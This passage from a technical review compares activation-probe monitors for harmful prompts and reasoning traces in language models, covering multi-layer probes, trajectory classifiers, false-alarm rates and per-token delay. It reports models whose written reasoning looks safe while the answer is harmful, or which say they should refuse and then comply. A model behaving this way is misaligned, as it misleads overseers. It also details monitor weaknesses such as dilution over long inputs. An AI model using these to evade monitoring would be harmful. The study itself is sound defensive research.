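Sim and Park ran a test of this kind on harmful prompts instead of lies. They built a detector, Geometry-Lite, from separate features for position and movement, so that they could remove either kind and measure how much performance dropped. They also compared it with ordinary linear probes and with a network that receives only displacements. All the detectors except one weaker baseline used the hidden states of the prompt's last token.

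### How Geometry-Lite separates position from movement

The experiment covered nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with about 1 to 70 billion parameters. The prompts came from seven safety benchmarks, which include jailbreaks, messages from real users and harmless questions that sound dangerous. Sim and Park trained the detectors on 70% of the prompts and tested them on the remaining prompts, about 870, using three random splits.

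At each layer, Geometry-Lite converts the hidden state into three margins, each positive on the safe side of a boundary and negative on the unsafe side. The first is the score of a linear probe trained at that layer. The second is the distance to the average unsafe state minus the distance to the average safe state. The third is a similar comparison using the eight nearest training examples of each class.

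Each kind of margin gives one number per layer, and 13 features summarise the resulting profile. Suppose a model has four layers, with margins of 2, −1, 1 and −3:

| Group | Features | Values in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Final margin, lowest margin, share of layers below zero, total amount below zero, average change | −3, −3, 50%, 4, −1.67 |
| Change | Total downward movement | 7 |
| Shape | First layer below zero, variability of the changes, path length, directness | 2, 2.62, 9, 0.56 |

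The level group also includes the lowest margin and the share of margins below zero in the last third of the layers, and the change group includes the downward movement in those layers. Logistic regression combines all 39 features into one score.

### Scores on familiar benchmarks

The most important competing method is the multi-layer linear probe, which trains a linear probe at every layer and combines their scores with logistic regression, without computing changes between hidden states. The class-average version replaces each layer's trained weights with the difference between the average safe and unsafe states. The displacement network is Damirchi and colleagues' LSTM, adapted to process only the last token's displacements, from the first layer to the last.

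| Detector | AUROC | Unsafe prompts caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Best single-layer probe | 0.941 | 68.6% |
| Multi-layer class-average probe | 0.911 | 57.4% |
| Displacement network | 0.945 | 69.4% |
| Multi-layer linear probe | 0.954 | 74.7% |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 75.0% |

Most of Geometry-Lite's improvement over the best single-layer probe comes from using many layers. Its AUROC is 0.014 higher, and the multi-layer linear probe achieves 0.013 of that gain without any movement features. At a 5% false positive rate, Geometry-Lite raises the true positive rate by 6.4 percentage points, and the multi-layer probe raises it by 6.1.

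*ForeSight* (2026), a paper on forecasting harmfulness early, also found a benefit from combining layers. Its detector reached an F1 score of 73 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 60 for the best single-layer probe. But the detector also selects which entries of the hidden states to use, so the extra layers may not explain the whole difference.

The class-average probe uses every layer but does worse than the best single layer, so using more layers doesn't automatically help. How a probe turns each layer's state into a score also matters.

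At a false-positive rate of 1%, Geometry-Lite caught 40.9% of unsafe prompts, while the multi-layer linear probe caught 38.5%. This lead is hard to interpret. Geometry-Lite led by 12 points on Qwen3 14B, but the linear probe led by 9 points on Gemma 2 27B. Geometry-Lite also uses two kinds of margin that the linear probe lacks, so any lead may come from those rather than from movement.

The displacement network's lower score doesn't show that displacements are less informative either. For Llama 3.1 8B, an LSTM of the size Sim and Park describe has about 4.5 million weights, compared with about 130,000 for the linear probes, and they had only about 2,000 training prompts. They used the same settings for every model and didn't train an identical LSTM on the hidden states. They also gave the network less input than its designers intended. When Damirchi and colleagues trained on ARC-Challenge,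 restricting their network to the last token lowered its accuracy on other benchmarks from 79.3% to 73.7%.

### Removing position or movement

The ablation avoids comparing different networks, because it changes only which features the final logistic regression receives. With all three kinds of margin, the level features alone had an AUROC of 0.954, downward movement alone had 0.900, shape alone had 0.851, and all the features together had 0.955. Once the detector has the level features, movement adds almost nothing on average.

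Movement changes a few individual decisions. Sim and Park compared the level-only version with the full detector on 23,481 predictions across all models and splits. The full detector corrected 108 mistakes and introduced 62 new ones, which raised accuracy from 88.4% to 88.6%. The full detector also adds shape features, which may account for some of these changes.

Downward movement by itself does fairly well, but it isn't independent of position. If $D$ is the total downward movement and $S$ is the path length of the margin profile, then

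$$D = \frac{S - (m_L - m_1)}{2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_L$ are the first and last margins. In the example, $D = (9 + 5)/2 = 7$. A prompt that ends far on the unsafe side will therefore usually have a large $D$, so some of the 0.900 may reflect where the profile ends.

The formula also shows that the feature groups overlap, because average change (in the level group) and path length (in the shape group) together determine total downward movement, $D$. A linear classifier in the full detector therefore gains no new information from $D$. Only the version of $D$ for the last third of the layers could add any.

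A more serious limitation is that a change in the margin isn't the same as movement of the hidden state. Each layer has its own boundary, so the margin can change even if the hidden state stays still. For the linear margin, with weights $w_\ell$ and constant $b_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, the change is

$$m_{\ell+1} - m_\ell = w_{\ell+1} \cdot (h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell) + (w_{\ell+1} - w_\ell) \cdot h_\ell + (b_{\ell+1} - b_\ell)$$

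Only the first term contains the displacement. The second depends on the old position and the change in the boundary, and the third is the same for every prompt. The ablation therefore shows that changes in the margin add little, which is a weaker result than showing that displacements add little. The displacement network is a more direct test of displacements, though it has the problems described above.

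Sim and Park also measured how well individual changes separate safe from unsafe prompts. In the last third of the layers, the gap between the two classes, relative to the variation within them, was 2.18 for margins and 0.10 for changes from one layer to the next. This comparison makes movement look weaker than it is, because a margin reflects everything the model has computed so far, while a change reflects one layer. If the gap grew evenly over 20 layers, each layer would add a twentieth of it.

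### A result in favour of shape

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using a similar design. Their detector, HERALD, also scores the last prompt token at every layer. It summarises the scores in seven features, including the final score, the share of steps where the score rises, the curvature and the onset layer (the first layer where the score exceeds a threshold). A small neural network then classifies the prompt from these features.

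They compared these features with the raw scores used to compute them. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over eight benchmarks.

| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer's score | 84.7 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| All layers' scores, small network | 85.2 | 85.0 | 88.4 |
| All layers' scores, recurrent network | 85.7 | 85.3 | 88.9 |
| Seven features, small network | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

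The same small network does about one point better with the seven features than with the raw scores. The features can't contain more information than the scores, so the gain must come from making that information easier to learn. That would still be useful in a detector.

The comparison has a flaw, though. Mohammad and Bayazıt report 288 parameters for both small networks, but a network with 32 inputs and the same 32 internal units would need more than 1,000. Either the reported size is wrong or the network on raw scores had far fewer internal units. The final classifier also matters. When logistic regression replaced the small network, the seven features scored 85.3 on Llama, almost the same as the network on raw scores.

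The most useful feature in HERALD was the onset layer, which depends on the order of the layers but not on speed. Removing it lowered the score by 0.9 points on each model, while removing curvature lowered it by 0.2 or 0.3. HERALD is therefore better evidence that a signal's timing is useful than that its movement is.

Mohammad and Bayazıt explain the result by arguing that a jailbreak's purpose is disguised and emerges gradually through the layers. But on Llama, jailbreaks crossed the threshold earlier than direct harmful requests, at about layer 7 on average compared with about layer 14. These figures would fit better with the model responding early to the style of jailbreaks.

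### What happens on an unfamiliar benchmark

The case for movement is stronger when the test prompts come from a new source. Sim and Park trained each detector on six of the seven benchmarks and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every benchmark. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the nine models.

| Benchmark left out | Best single layer | Multi-layer linear | Class averages | Displacement network | Geometry-Lite |
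|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.733 | 0.742 | 0.763 |
| ToxicChat | 0.751 | 0.799 | 0.877 | 0.818 | 0.798 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.870 | 0.900 | 0.906 | 0.902 | 0.903 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.937 | 0.879 | 0.862 |
| XSTest | 0.975 | 0.990 | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.996 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.835 | 0.965 | 0.920 | 0.984 | 0.990 |
| DoNotAnswer | 0.880 | 0.933 | 0.868 | 0.968 | 0.974 |
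| Average | 0.842 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.897 | 0.898 |

The displacement network clearly beats the best single-layer probe and is slightly ahead of the multi-layer linear probe. It was behind the linear probe on familiar benchmarks, so displacements may transfer better, as Damirchi and colleagues argue. They found a similarly small advantage for displacements over hidden states when they tested toxic-text detectors on an unfamiliar benchmark.

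But most of the network's lead over the single-layer probe again comes from using many layers. The multi-layer linear probe achieves 0.047 of the 0.055 gain, and the remaining 0.008 shrinks to less than 0.004 without the DoNotAnswer benchmark. Geometry-Lite's level features alone averaged 0.898, so a detector can match the displacement network with almost no information about movement.

Sim and Park chose BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF as the hard benchmarks before comparing the methods. On these three, the displacement network and the multi-layer linear probe are nearly tied, at 0.821 and 0.822. The class-average probe does best, at 0.839, mainly because of ToxicChat.

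Movement features do help slightly on these benchmarks if the detector must keep false positives at 5%:

| Features or margins used | AUROC | Unsafe prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Level features | 0.821 | 29.8% |
| Level and downward movement | 0.823 | 30.4% |
| All features | 0.821 | 29.1% |
| All features, linear margin only | 0.825 | 33.8% |
| All features, class-average margin only | 0.837 | 37.5% |

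Adding downward movement catches another 0.6% of the unsafe prompts, but then adding shape more than cancels that gain. Changing the margin has a much larger effect. A detector that uses only the class-average margin catches 8.4 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts than one that uses all three.

A static probe can also improve on unfamiliar data without using more layers. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify the input, then applied a linear probe to the hidden state at the end of the instruction. On datasets left out of training, this raised the average AUROC by 0.038 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.032 on Gemma 4 12B and 0.006 on Qwen3.5 9B. Using the meaningless labels A and B in the instruction worked about as well as using "malicious" and "benign". On Llama and Gemma, the gain is several times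 the displacement network's lead over the multi-layer linear probe, although Sim and Park used different datasets.

### Why class averages survive the change

An optimised boundary uses whatever best separates the training prompts, including quirks of the benchmarks they came from. A class-average probe has as many weights, but they aren't tuned for accuracy.

Suppose hidden states had only two entries. The first reflects harmful meaning. It averages 1 for unsafe prompts and 0 for safe ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The second reflects a formatting habit that happens to be more common among the unsafe training prompts. It averages 0.2 for unsafe prompts and 0 for safe ones, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

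The class-average weights are the differences between the averages, (1, 0.2), so the score depends mostly on meaning. If the entries vary independently, the weights that best separate the classes are these differences divided by each entry's variance, which gives (1, 80) and a score that depends mostly on formatting. The table shows the gap between the classes in standard deviations, first on the training benchmarks and then on a new benchmark where safe and unsafe prompts have the same formatting.

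| Probe | Training benchmarks | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Optimised boundary | 4.12 | 0.24 |

Sim and Park found a weaker version of the same pattern. When they left out one of the three hard benchmarks, the linear boundary's separation fell on average from 2.80 on the training data to 0.85 on the omitted benchmark. The separation for class averages fell only from 1.06 to 0.95.

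Other experiments show that probes pick up such quirks. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B. The probe's AUROC was 0.996 on new prompts from the datasets used in training and 0.912 on datasets not used in training. A classifier could identify from the hidden states which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from, with 89% accuracy. Since 11 of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, identifying one of these was enough to determine the prompt's label.

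Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested probes on harmful requests they had made harmless while keeping the phrasing, such as by asking how to make bread instead of a bomb. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe correctly classified only 21% of the altered AdvBench prompts as harmless. After the researchers rephrased them, it classified 96% correctly, so the original phrasing had caused most of the false alarms.

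Subtracting one class's average from the other's can also cancel some irrelevant features. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if every harmful example has a harmless partner, the subtraction removes whatever the partners share. In a mixture of unpaired benchmarks, it removes only features that are equally common in both classes.

The direction between class averages also seems to depend less on the choice of examples than a trained probe's weights do. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compared directions computed from two halves of the same data. On English text in one small model, the agreement was 0.72 for class averages and 0.18 for trained probe weights. The comparison somewhat favours class averages, because the researchers chose the layer where the class-average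 directions agreed best.

Class averages do not always transfer better. They did worse than the multi-layer linear probe on BeaverTails and DoNotAnswer. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a class-average probe trained on textbook-style medical questions beat logistic regression by 0.07 AUROC on clinical shorthand, the least familiar style, but the two were about equal on other styles. Mohammad and Bayazıt found that accounting for variation within each class improved F1 by 0.5 to 0.8 points over class averages, even though most of their test benchmarks were absent from training. They stabilised their estimate of that variation with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which may have limited overfitting.

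Benchmark quirks may explain only part of the problem. Fomin tried removing the directions that identify datasets, along with other standard remedies, but none closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data.

### Limits of the comparison

Geometry-Lite tests one token per prompt, before the model starts to answer, so its results don't cover movement from token to token. Its features are also hand-made summaries of three margins. A different summary might extract more information from the same path, as HERALD's onset layer suggests.

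The labels mark harmful requests, not lies or factual errors. Many layers may represent the harmful content of a request, which would favour detectors that use position. There may not be a similar signal across layers when the model is about to answer a question falsely. The result is therefore a reason to require the same comparison for hallucinations and deception, but not a basis for predicting its outcome.

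The prompts are also all single messages. Kramár and colleagues found that multi-turn conversations are harder for probes, and Sim and Park leave that setting to future work.

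## Probe scores over a reasoning trace: a comparison with a single score

Reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens before they answer, so a probe that runs at every token produces a long curve of scores. Sim and Park found that position accounts for nearly all of the performance on prompts, but movement could matter more over a longer curve. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested whether this curve, called the probe trajectory, predicts a harmful answer or a mathematical error better than the same probe's final score.

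### One probe, used in two ways

Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters: a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, four Qwen3 models and two Gemma 4 models. For harm, they used four safety datasets and labelled each model's answers with a separate classifier, WildGuard. For mathematics, they used GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They report AUROC as a percentage.

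The probe computes a score at each of 12 or 14 layers from its running maxima, then takes a weighted sum of these scores. The score can fall even though the maxima can't. For example, if two dimensions have weights of 1 and −1, a first token of (2, 0) gives a score of 2. If the second token is (1, 3), the maxima become (2, 3) and the score drops to −1.

The final score draws on many layers and on every token up to the end of the reasoning, so the trajectory method can't outperform it merely by using more layers or tokens.

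However, the labels differ, and only the trajectory method learns from the monitored model's behaviour. To train the harm probe, the researchers pasted conversations from a dataset into a template asking about harmful content, and kept the dataset's labels. They then computed 55 features of each curve and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict what the monitored model did.

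### How much depends on pooling

The choice of pooling makes a larger difference than most of the gains from using trajectories. The table shows the average AUROC of static probes across the seven models on WildGuardTest, the test portion of the WildGuardMix safety dataset.

| Training data for the probe | Last token | Average pooling | Maximum pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in a template | 70.5 | 93.1 | 92.1 |
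| Responses alone in a template | 53.3 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| Conversations without a template | 78.7 | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| The model's own reasoning and behaviour | 85.5 | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| Average | 72.0 | 91.3 | 92.5 |

The last-token probe did worse than both pooled probes in all 28 combinations of model and training data. A trajectory method compared only with a last-token probe could therefore show a 20-point gain without using token order.

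Part of the last-token probe's weakness probably comes from its training data. In the training template, the last token ends a statement about whether the content is harmful, but at run time it is wherever the reasoning stopped. Training on the model's own reasoning raises the last-token score by 15 points and the pooled scores by only 2 to 4.

The average-pooling and last-token probes also use a different type of classifier from the maximum-pooling probe, so the fairest comparison is between 72.0 and 91.3. The small gap between average and maximum pooling could come from the difference in classifiers.

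An earlier version of the paper reported that average pooling performed near chance, because the number format used had too little precision. The classifier compares two large scores that differ by very little, and in this format 2,003 and 2,001 both round to 2,000. With the error corrected, average pooling became a strong competitor.

The best way to pool token scores depends on how long the evidence lasts. Suppose a 1,000-token trace contains a 20-token harmful passage whose tokens each score 5, and the rest score 0. The average is only 0.1. The maximum is 5, but one stray token scoring 5 would produce the same maximum. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes a compromise that averages the scores in a sliding window and takes the highest average. With a ten-token window, the passage still gets 5, but the stray token gets 0.5. Kramár and colleagues had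 a similar reason for using maxima on long inputs, where they found that probes using weighted averages raised too many false alarms.

### Where the trajectory classifier gains

The main evidence for trajectories comes from 112 combinations of four probe-training datasets, four test datasets and seven models. Chrabąszcz and colleagues grouped these combinations by the static probe's AUROC.

| Static AUROC | Combinations | Average gain | Improved | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
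|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 34 | 21.7 | 34 | 30 | 0 |
| 70 to 80 | 29 | 6.8 | 27 | 22 | 0 |
| 80 or above | 49 | 0.0 | 28 | 17 | 14 |

The trajectory classifier thus helps most where the static probe does poorly, typically on a dataset unlike the one used for training. When trained on WildGuardMix and tested on Aegis, another safety dataset, the static probe for Qwen3 14B scored 72.6 and the trajectory classifier scored 81.0. For Qwen3 4B, the static probe already scored 87.5, and the trajectory classifier did slightly worse, at 86.3.

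The curve could plausibly help because a harmful request raises the score while the model processes it, even if the model then refuses. In the average curves, the score drops at the start of the reasoning when the eventual answer is safe. A classifier given the scores before and after this point can tell a request the model will refuse from one it will fulfil. Maximum pooling also carries strong activations from the prompt into the final score. A static probe that pooled only over the reasoning might avoid this problem without using a trajectory.

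The pattern in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the gain is the trajectory score $T$ minus the static score $S$. Suppose $T$ and $S$ are unrelated and vary equally across combinations. Then

$$\text{corr}(T - S,\ S) = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx -0.71$$

so a strong negative correlation appears even though the trajectory method has no special ability to rescue weak probes. If $T$ varies less than $S$, the correlation gets closer to −1. That is the situation on Aegis, where static scores ranged from 30.7 to 87.5 across the models and trajectory scores only from 78.6 to 86.3.

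The gains are still real despite the arithmetic. A monitor that scores about 80 on unfamiliar data, regardless of the model, is useful if the alternative sometimes scores 31. But because of the arithmetic, we can't use the correlation to explain why the trajectory classifier does better.

### Labels and reversed scores

Two of the static probes on Aegis scored below 50. The probe for Gemma 4 12B scored 30.7, so it usually rated harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. Reversing its scores would give 69.3 and shrink the trajectory classifier's gain from about 49 points to about 11. For Gemma 4 31B, reversing the scores would raise the static result only from 46.2 to 53.8, leaving a gain of about 30 points.

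Whether the reversed score is a fair baseline depends on which labels are available. Anyone with labelled examples from Aegis would notice the problem and flip the sign. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained one version of the trajectory classifier on Aegis. That version scored 93.3 for Gemma 4 12B and should be compared with a baseline of at least 69.3. The version that scored 80.2 was trained only on WildGuardMix, where the same probe scored 86.2 without being reversed, so its training data would have given no reason to flip the sign.

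Refitting the static baseline with the same behaviour labels would show how much those labels contribute. The refitted baseline could be a random forest given the final score from each of the 12 or 14 layers. Logistic regression on a single final score wouldn't be enough, because it either preserves or reverses the ranking of the cases, and AUROC depends only on that ranking. If the random forest matched the trajectory classifier on unfamiliar datasets, the gain would come from the labels. If it did worse, the earlier scores would contain information the final ones lack, and shuffling each curve before computing its features would then test whether order matters.

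Neither the main paper nor its appendices report such a baseline. The closest is the static probe trained on the model's own reasoning and behaviour, which the researchers tested only on WildGuardTest. The table compares it with the other methods on that benchmark. The first two probes in the table were trained on the template.

| Model | Final score, maximum pooling | Average pooling | Maximum pooling, behaviour labels | Trajectory classifier |
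|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | 92.8 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 96.0 | 95.3 | 96.8 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 95.7 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 95.9 | 93.4 | 97.2 | 96.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.6 | 93.5 | 95.8 | 96.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 86.2 | 95.3 | 96.3 | 97.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.7 | 90.3 | 93.4 | 96.1 |
| Average | 91.8 | 93.1 | 96.0 | 96.4 |

(The first column averages 91.8 instead of the 92.1 given earlier because the paper reports slightly different scores for two of the models in different places.)

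On familiar data, most of the trajectory classifier's gain over the final score is available without a trajectory. The trajectory classifier improves on the final score by 4.6 points on average. The static probe with behaviour labels improves on it by 4.2 points and outperforms the trajectory classifier on three of the seven models.

The two Gemma models, which account for much of the gain across the 112 combinations, had an unusually weak baseline. Switching that baseline from maximum to average pooling, without using behaviour labels, recovers 9.1 of the 11.5 points that the trajectory classifier gains on the 12B model and 8.6 of the 14.4 points on the 31B model. The weak baseline might also explain some of the two models' large gains on other datasets, but checking this would require average-pooling results for those datasets.

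The comparison is also imperfect in the other direction, because retraining the probe adjusts tens of millions of weights, while the random forest receives only 55 numbers per trace. Even if both perform equally well, the trajectory may be a convenient way to adapt an existing probe. The largest gains occurred on unfamiliar datasets, where a probe retrained on behaviour labels might transfer badly.

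Static scores on Aegis can also vary widely with the pooling method. Replacing maximum pooling with attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token, raised the score for R1-Distill Llama from 73.3 to 79.1 but lowered the score for Qwen3 14B from 72.5 to 47.1. The 5.8-point gain is nearly as large as the trajectory classifier's, and the 25.4-point loss is much larger.

### Final level for harm, volatility for errors

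Chrabąszcz and colleagues used SHAP values to estimate how much each feature contributed to the classifier's predictions. For harm, the important features included the final score, the ratio of the final score to the highest score, and the average score over the last third of the reasoning, all of which depend on where the curve ends.

This fits Sim and Park's finding for prompts and strengthens the case for a refitted baseline. If the random forest relies heavily on the final score, much of its advantage over that score alone may come from learning how to use the score.

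The exact choice of features seems to matter little. A public set of generic time-series statistics called catch22 came within 0.7 points of the 55 features on WildGuardTest and did better on Aegis for five of the seven models. A small neural network trained directly on the curves showed a similar pattern on the four models tested, with clear gains on Aegis for the two whose static probes were weakest.

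For mathematical errors, the important features describe the volatility of the probe's score, meaning how often its curve crosses its own average and how much its step-to-step changes vary. The curve's overall slope also matters. These features do measure movement, but of the probe's score rather than the hidden states.

These features could partly reflect trace length. Suppose a curve stays at 0.2, jumps once to 0.8 and stays there. The variance of its step-to-step changes is about 0.0009 in a 400-token trace and 0.00014 in a 2,500-token trace, although the jump is the same. Chrabąszcz and colleagues removed the token count from the features, but length still affects the others. Comparing right and wrong answers whose traces are equally long would show how much length matters.

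In other measurements, wrong answers don't always involve more movement. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that the entropy of attention, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens, varied more within incorrect answers. But *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) found that a reasoning model's hidden states changed more in correct traces than in incorrect ones, especially on subjects that require a lot of reasoning. The findings are compatible, because a hidden state can move a long way without changing a probe's score.

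### Predicting mathematical errors

The static probe for mathematics was trained on ProcessBench, a dataset of solutions with labelled reasoning errors. To test transfer between topics, Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the trajectory classifier on six of the seven subjects in MATH and tested it on the seventh. The classifier beat the static probe by 6.3 points on average, and in 38 of the 49 combinations of model and subject.

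The gain varied widely between models. It was 16.4 points for Gemma 4 12B, 13.7 for Gemma 4 31B and between 2.6 and 6.6 for the Qwen3 models, while R1-Distill Llama lost 3.4 points. Only eight of the 49 differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and seven of those came from Gemma 4 12B. The more accurate models made as few as six to eight errors in some subjects, so the test was unlikely to detect a modest gain for them.

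The classifier also had an advantage in this test because it was trained on the monitored model's results on MATH, and the static probe wasn't. When the researchers trained it on one mathematics dataset and tested it on the other, the gains disappeared for most models. For the five Qwen3 and Llama models, the classifier didn't beat the static probe on either dataset, and it did substantially worse on GSM8K. It did beat the static probe on both datasets for Gemma 4 31B and on GSM8K for Gemma 4 12B.

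An earlier draft reached the opposite conclusion. It trained and tested the classifier on different parts of the same evaluation set and reported the best of three classifiers for each combination. Chrabąszcz and colleagues acknowledge that these choices together reversed the result. The features of a mathematical error therefore seem to depend on the dataset, at least for these five models.

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare two classifiers trained on the same correctness labels. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve GSM8K problems in numbered steps and saved the hidden state just before each step and just before the final answer. A logistic regression on the state before the final answer had an AUROC of 81, averaged over layers. Adding the displacement from the last step raised the AUROC to 83.

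With the labels matched, movement adds about two points. Even this gain could come from the extra state, because a linear classifier given both hidden states could learn the same rule. Sun and colleagues conclude that correctness depends on how the model reaches its final state as well as where it ends up, but they don't report the two-state control for the late steps. They do report it for the first two steps, where the displacement alone scored 63 and the two states together scored 61. The displacement contains less information than the two states, so its slight lead may come from a smaller input being easier to train on.

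They also checked whether solution length explained the result. The number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 65, and the trajectory features still scored about 85 at the best layer after they balanced the lengths of correct and incorrect solutions. Transfer was again poor: a classifier that scored 87 on GSM8K fell to 73 on harder mathematics and 64 on general knowledge questions. It fell to 60 on GSM8K itself when the prompt no longer required numbered steps.

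### When the reasoning text hides the outcome

Monitoring hidden states during reasoning would be most useful where the written reasoning looks safe but the answer is harmful. This happened in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. In one example, a user asked for help with prank calls. Qwen3 4B wrote that its suggestions should be harmless, then proposed pretending to be a stranded hiker. WildGuard labelled this as harmful.

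Chrabąszcz and colleagues collected 508 such cases and set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of safe answers. The static probe caught 38.4% of the cases and the trajectory classifier 42.1%, a difference of about 19 cases. The trajectory classifier did better in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers don't present it as an advantage.

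The low detection rates may have several causes. The prank-call answer looks more like poor judgement than a concealed plan, and if the model never represented the suggestion as harmful, a probe may have had little to detect. Some of the mismatches could also be labelling errors, since WildGuard labelled both the reasoning and the answers.

Across all the cases in WildGuardTest, probes did better than language models that read the reasoning. The best of three language models had an average AUROC of 82.2. However, the language models were given only the reasoning, while the probes had hidden states from both the user's prompt and the reasoning.

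Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, ran a fairer comparison, in which the text monitors also received the prompt. Their probe was a logistic regression on the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the reasoning, trained to predict whether the model's answer would be safe. On the StrongREJECT benchmark with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the probe had an F1 score of 69.1 for identifying safe answers, compared with 52.1 for GPT-4.1-nano and 43.6 for a text classifier trained on the same labels.

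In one example from Chan and colleagues, the model wrote that a request was illegal and that it should not help, then gave the instructions anyway. They found that such reasoning misled both people and language models. Their probe used only one hidden state, so its advantage over reading the text doesn't depend on tracking changes over the trace.

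## False alarms, delay and computing cost

Chrabąszcz and colleagues set their thresholds to flag 5% of safe answers, and many of the other tests use similar rates. Whether a service could tolerate 5% depends on how rare attacks are and on what happens after an alarm.

### From error rates to alarms

Suppose a service receives a million requests, and one in 1,000 is an attack. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate flags 950 of the 1,000 attacks and 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless requests. Only 1.9% of its alarms are right. If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are attacks, the general formula is

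$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Catching every attack would raise the share only to 2.0%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. The difficulty is that a stricter threshold also misses attacks. The table applies the formula to the results of Manifold Trajectory Kinetics on optimised-suffix jailbreaks, again assuming one attack per 1,000 requests.

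| False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms per million requests | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93% | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 74% | 9,990 | 6.9% |
| 0.1% | 19% | 999 | 16% |

The last row is a rough guide at best, because each test had 500 harmless prompts and 0.1% of 500 is half a prompt.

False alarms are a smaller problem for hallucination detectors. If a model gets one answer in five wrong and a detector flags 95% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones, 83% of its alarms are correct. Strategic lies are presumably much rarer in ordinary use, so deception detectors probably have the same problem as jailbreak detectors.

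A high false-positive rate matters less if an alarm only triggers a second check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long trial at Anthropic in which a probe flagged about 5.5% of real traffic and a second classifier then examined the flagged exchanges. The system as a whole would have refused 0.05% of requests. That figure includes any real attacks, so the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%. At that rate, someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day would have a 26% chance of at least one wrongful refusal in a month, if refusals fell evenly on all users.

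### Testing every token

A monitor that checks every token gets many chances to be wrong. If each harmless token has a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm, and the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 tokens is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If scores moved together in blocks of ten tokens, 1,000 tokens would give only 100 independent chances for a false alarm, and the probability of at least one would be 9.5%.

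Kramár and colleagues measured how prompt length affects real probes. They attached whole code repositories to ordinary coding requests, which produced prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, and did the same with harmful requests. They left each probe's threshold at the value chosen on short prompts.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
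|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0% |
| Highest ten-token weighted average | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Averaging over all the tokens dilutes a short attack so much that it goes undetected. The methods that take a maximum detect every attack but also flag most long code. Kramár and colleagues selected the probe in the last row for their further experiments, and its false-positive rate barely rises with length.

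In their results, the standard probe with attention pooling flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed 88% of the long attacks, although they describe it as flagging too many long prompts. Dilution seems to affect its weighted average too.

### Smoothing and delay

Smoothing over 16 independent scores cuts their random variation to a quarter, which allows a lower threshold for the same false-alarm rate. The benefit is smaller if the scores are correlated.

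Smoothing the scores delays detection. In the table, a score jumps from zero to a steady higher level when harmful content begins. The moving average gives each new score a weight of 2/17, which reduces independent noise as much as a 16-token window does.

| Rule | Tokens to alarm if the new level is twice the threshold | If it is 10% above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the last 16 scores | 8 | 15 |
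| Moving average, weight 2/17 | 6 | 20 |

A persistence rule, which requires several high scores in a row, adds delay. TrajGuard, from Liu and colleagues, requires three, which delays an alarm by two tokens. If each score had an independent 0.5% chance of exceeding the threshold, requiring three instead of one would make an alarm at any given position 40,000 times less likely. In their test, the same change reduced the full system's added false positives only about sixfold. TrajGuard smooths its scores first, so a high score is usually followed by another.

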